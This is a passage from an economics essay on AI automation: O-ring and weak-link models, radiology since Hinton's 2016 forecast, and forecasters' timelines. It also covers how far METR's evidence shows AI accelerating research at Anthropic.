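Here k is capital, α sets how much capital matters, n is the number of tasks, and B is output per worker, with one unit of capital, if everyone works perfectly. Each q is the average share of the product's value that remains after one worker's task. A q of 0.95 can mean a one-in-20 chance of ruining the product or a guaranteed loss of 5% of its value. The middle of the formula is the product rule for a series system, and Kremer likewise assumes that mistakes are independent. He also assumes that a firm cannot replace one skilled worker with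 two less skilled ones.

Under this formula, the value of doing one task well depends on how well all the others are done. If ten tasks each have a q of 90%, the product keeps 35% of its value, and raising one task to 99% adds 3.5 percentage points. If machines do the other nine perfectly, the same improvement adds nine points. Better automation therefore makes the remaining human task more valuable and increases the incentive to automate it.

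Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, apply the model to a worker who divides a fixed number of hours among n tasks. A machine can take over any task at a fixed quality, θ, and the worker then spends the freed time on the rest. Imas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, sets out the condition for output to rise when the firm automates k tasks:

θ^k × (ah/(n − k))^(n − k) > (ah/n)^n

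Suppose a worker divides a fixed number of hours equally among ten tasks, and the quality of each task is proportional to the time spent on it. If a machine takes over five of the tasks, the worker can spend twice as long on each of the other five and so double their quality. Output then rises even if the machine does its five tasks only a little more than half as well as the worker did.

Gans and Goldfarb conclude that partial automation can raise wages, and that firms may adopt several tools at once even when the technology improves smoothly. They also conclude that indices which add up the tasks exposed to AI overstate how many people will lose their jobs. The direction of the effect is plausible, but its size depends on quality rising in proportion to time without limit. Few lawyers would negotiate twice as well if they had twice as long. In the same example, a machine no better than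 the worker would raise output 32-fold.

Higher output per worker doesn't guarantee jobs either. In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, Gans discusses a remark by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that if AI does 90% of a job, "everyone does the 10 percent of the job". That happens only if customers want enough of the cheaper or better service. In Imas's example, ten workers who each made one calculator a day learn to make ten each. If people buy no more calculators than before, nine workers lose their jobs.

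A reader of Imas's essay argued that a firm has little reason to automate one task in a job of 20 if it still has to employ someone for the other 19, but a strong reason to automate the last remaining task. Workers could therefore become more valuable for years and then lose their jobs suddenly, and healthy employment figures beforehand would give little warning.

Two other models differ on how long people will keep doing the last tasks. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (2026) assumes that each further gain in AI accuracy costs more than the one before, and finds that firms often do best to stop permanently at partial automation. Demirer, Horton and Immorlica (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, treat a job as a sequence of steps and find that a firm may give AI a step that people still do better, because AI already does the steps on either side. They also show that, in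 practice, AI is more likely to do a step when it also does the neighbouring ones.

### Weak links in the whole economy

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, extend the reasoning from jobs to national income. They call the tasks that hold back production weak links. How tightly a weak link binds depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. At zero, tasks are useful only in fixed proportions, and at one or above, no task is essential. If tasks that account for a share s of costs become infinitely productive and nothing else changes, output rises by this factor:

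gain = (1 / (1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

| Tasks made infinitely productive | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software, 2% of the economy | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| Cognitive work, a third of the economy | 1.19 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| 95% of everything | 3.6 | 20 | 8,000 |

Jones and Tonetti use an elasticity of substitution of 0.3. At 0.5 their formula becomes the bottleneck formula, and at 0.75 the limit is very weak, so the argument depends heavily on a number that economists cannot measure well for technology that doesn't exist yet. The calculation also assumes that everyone stays in their present job. If the people and machines freed from cognitive work were equally productive at the remaining tasks, the gain at 0.3 would be about 78% instead of 19%. Retraining accountants as electricians takes years, so the lower figure may be a fair guide to the short run.

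Jones and Tonetti also simulate the future, with automation speeding up the discovery of ideas that lead to more automation. In one version, machines keep improving as fast as they have in American private business since 1950, and incomes in 2060 are only 13% above their existing trend. In the other, machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth then approaches 10% a year by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless people have to do some essential tasks forever. The simulations rest on estimates of which tasks machines took over in the past. Jones and Tonetti got these estimates by querying ChatGPT and call them "heroic".

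Jones concludes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) that large gains will come only after machines take over the vast majority of weak links. He adds that weak links may make the dangers arrive sooner, since an attacker needs to break only one. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) endorses his case for modest growth in the medium term.

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, objects that the model spreads new ideas across tasks in a fixed pattern, although companies would have a strong incentive to aim research at the bottlenecks. The model also has no separate loop in which AI improves AI. Coey admits that suggesting these changes is much easier than building a model with them. Bayesian Investor (2026), in *Weak links and limits to economic growth*, expects growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, mainly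 because automation will come sooner than Jones is willing to consider. Both sides accept that a few unautomated tasks can hold back everything else, but they disagree about how long those tasks will stay unautomated, which the growth model cannot settle.

### Radiologists ten years after Hinton's forecast

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists. He thought it obvious that deep learning would outperform them within five years, though he said it might take ten, and ten years have now passed.

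He was partly right about the software. *Three Ways to Think About AI and Jobs* reports that the US Food and Drug Administration has approved more than 1,000 AI tools for radiology, and that some detect injuries or diseases more accurately than specialists. But the profession has not declined. The number of radiologists has risen by 17% since 2016, and vacancy rates are close to their highest ever. Average pay has gone from about $350,000 to $570,000, an increase of roughly a fifth after adjusting for consumer prices, which rose by about a third over the period.

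*The Turing Trap* (2022) counts 26 tasks besides reading images in the US government's description of a radiologist's job, including comforting a worried patient and agreeing a care plan with other doctors. If reading images took half of a radiologist's day, software that did it instantly and perfectly would at most double the number of patients each radiologist could handle. Hospitals with unfilled posts could use that extra capacity without dismissing anyone.

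Even reading scans is hard to automate completely. A doctor using a tool that detects one disease well still has to look for everything else on the scan. The Atlantic's *A Better Way to Think About AI* (2025) describes a problem with CheXpert, a system for assessing X-rays. When its assessment differed from the radiologist's, she could accept its statistical best guess or trust her own judgement, but she couldn't discuss the case with it. If she has to examine every image herself before making that choice, the software saves her little time, however accurate it is.

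Radiology shows that a forecast about a task can come largely true while the forecast about the job fails. The job could still be automated, because a shortage of radiologists earning $570,000 is a strong incentive to automate more of their work, and most of the past decade's tools were much narrower than current general-purpose models.

### What forecasters assume about reliability

Forecasts of automation differ by decades, partly because they are about different events.

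| Forecaster | Event | Expected date |
|---|---|---|
| Andrej Karpathy, October 2025 | Agents can do an employee's work | In about ten years |
| Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, 2025 | AI transforms the economy | Over decades |
| Thomas Kwa, February 2026 | AI does 99% of AI research and development | Around 2032 |
| Dwarkesh Patel, November 2026 | AI matches the best AI researchers | In a couple of years |
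| Dwarkesh Patel, November 2026 | AI matches the best experts in every field | By 2030 |
| Ege Erdil, November 2026 | Full automation | 2040 (median) |

Karpathy told Patel that this would be the decade of agents, not the year of agents. He expects agents to gain nines through steady work, as self-driving cars did, and OpenAI's figures fit that well. Fatal errors on its two-to-four-hour research tasks have been falling by about half a nine a year, the pace Karpathy reported at Tesla. If that continues, agents will succeed on about 92% of such tasks in late 2028 and 99% in late 2030. Both dates are well within his decade, although the calculation extrapolates four years ahead from seven months of data and covers only one kind of work.

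Narayanan and Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in *AI as Normal Technology* that methods, products and adoption advance at different speeds, much as Brooks does with his time scales. They think developers learn to make a product reliable largely by using it in real settings, where caution limits how fast they can go. Their argument fits hospitals and roads but fits programming less well, since a programmer can adopt an agent today and discard its failures.

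METR researcher Kwa based his forecast on a model with only eight parameters, according to METR's *Notes*. His milestone is 99%, so the forecast does not require the last hundredth of the work to become reliable by 2032. Under the bottleneck formula, that hundredth would still limit the speed-up to a factor of 100, but this would hardly be a constraint in practice.

Patel used to think superintelligence was most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, he said he changed his mind in large part because of how fast mathematics had progressed. His reasoning assumes that researchers can discard wrong answers in AI development as easily as in mathematics. His forecast for every field by 2030 needs a further assumption, because most fields have no checker as good as Lean.

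Erdil gave his median in a debate that Patel published two weeks later. He also gave a chance of about 20% that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. In earlier writing he has stressed that research needs computing power and experiments as well as thought, so abundant thought alone would not speed it up without limit. Full automation also includes physical work, where the last mile is longest. That difference in scope could explain much of the gap between his 2040 and Patel's 2030.

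### Does AI research escape the last mile?

A driving system has to be right nearly every time, but a research system has to be right only occasionally, as long as somebody can tell when it is. Suppose one idea in 100 improves a model. An agent that tests 300 ideas has a 95% chance of finding at least one that works, and the failures waste only computing time. By this argument, agents that fail half the time can still do most of AI research, and the AI they produce then solves the reliability problems in all other automation.

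The test has to be reliable, however. If it wrongly passes 5% of bad ideas, those 300 trials produce about three real improvements and 15 false ones. Testing the 18 winners again would remove nearly all the false ones, as long as the second test did not share the first one's flaws. A small experiment can be repeated at little cost, but some ideas work only at the scale of a company's largest training run, which is expensive to repeat. Choosing which ideas deserve the computing time also takes judgement.

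The best evidence on how far this has gone comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and held about 15 interviews. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a factor of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised the staff who did the work. They were confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and they guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

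The central measurement, an index of benchmark scores, rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable analyses gave 1.1 to 2.9, and that including every developer's models gave 1.4. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds METR's warnings that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and that earlier progress may have been unusually slow, both of which would make the acceleration look bigger than it was.

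Anthropic's staff gave a far higher figure. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that users of the best internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR treats these informal polls as very weak evidence, but the bottleneck formula shows that both figures could be true. If 55% of what determines the pace of research became 12 times as fast and the other 45% did not change, research would be about twice as fast overall. The unchanged part could include waiting for experiments to finish. If it stayed at 45%, making staff infinitely productive would raise the speed-up only from about 2 to 2.2.

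There is some evidence against a bottleneck that strict. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. If researchers used to spend half their time on code, and could use code only in fixed proportion to their other work, they would have produced at most twice as much code. Either code can partly substitute for other work, or much of the extra code is worth little. In his analysis for METR (2026), Kwa favours the first explanation and infers that coding agents alone have more than doubled each researcher's effective output, though he notes that others at METR disagree. He also allows that other work could still be a serious bottleneck, but coding would then have to be at least 23 times as fast as before.

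METR found no bottleneck in algorithms, computing or data that would stop further progress over the next 12 months. It was not confident of this, because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it saw more data. Outsiders cannot check the conclusion because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In a reply quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended removing the evidence, saying the details would help other developers go faster. He agreed with many of the findings and said the speed-up was hard to quantify exactly.

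Some readers thought METR had confirmed that full automation of AI research was close. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, said that a naive extrapolation put it less than a year away. He also quotes Benjamin Todd, who extrapolated from Anthropic's data that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and do nearly all of it by the end of that year. Mowshowitz acknowledges that the estimates could be wrong or that bottlenecks could appear. He says METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration. An earlier post, *My picture of the present in AI*, had estimated that research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic was sped up by only about 1.6 times.

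These extrapolations cover the range where the last-mile problem would appear. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI was speeding up research mainly by assisting people, with only some signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more. In McCandlish's summary, AI could not yet make the most important contributions to training a model by itself. Under the bottleneck formula, if automated work takes no time, automating half the work doubles the speed, while a twentyfold speed-up requires automating 95%. People outside Anthropic cannot tell from the published figures whether the remaining human work is shrinking quickly or will last.

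Even so, the evidence suggests that AI research has a much shorter last mile than driving. Agents that often fail have already contributed to a large acceleration of AI research, whereas a car that often failed would be useless without a driver. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research by July.

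### Would faster research shorten the last mile elsewhere?

Automated researchers could help a robotaxi company by diagnosing faults, writing better simulators and finding methods that learn from fewer examples. The supply of people who can fix rare faults would no longer limit progress, and, as Coey suggests, companies could assign the automated researchers to whatever was still slowing their progress.

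They could not drive the test miles. Suppose that finding and fixing faults takes 60% of the time needed for each nine, and that accumulating road miles and testing the fixes takes the other 40%. If finding and fixing faults became instant, a developer that needed three and a half years per nine, as Waymo roughly did before 2020, would need about 17 months. That would shorten the last mile considerably but not eliminate it. To go faster, the developer would have to replace road miles with simulation, and regulators would have to accept the simulated results.

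Faster research could make some of the evidence harder to collect because, strictly speaking, each new version of the software needs its own test record. A fleet that drives 4 million miles a week logs about 17 million miles on a version that lasts a month, far short of the 275 million miles without a death in RAND's calculation. If automated researchers produce a better version every week, each version is replaced after 4 million miles.
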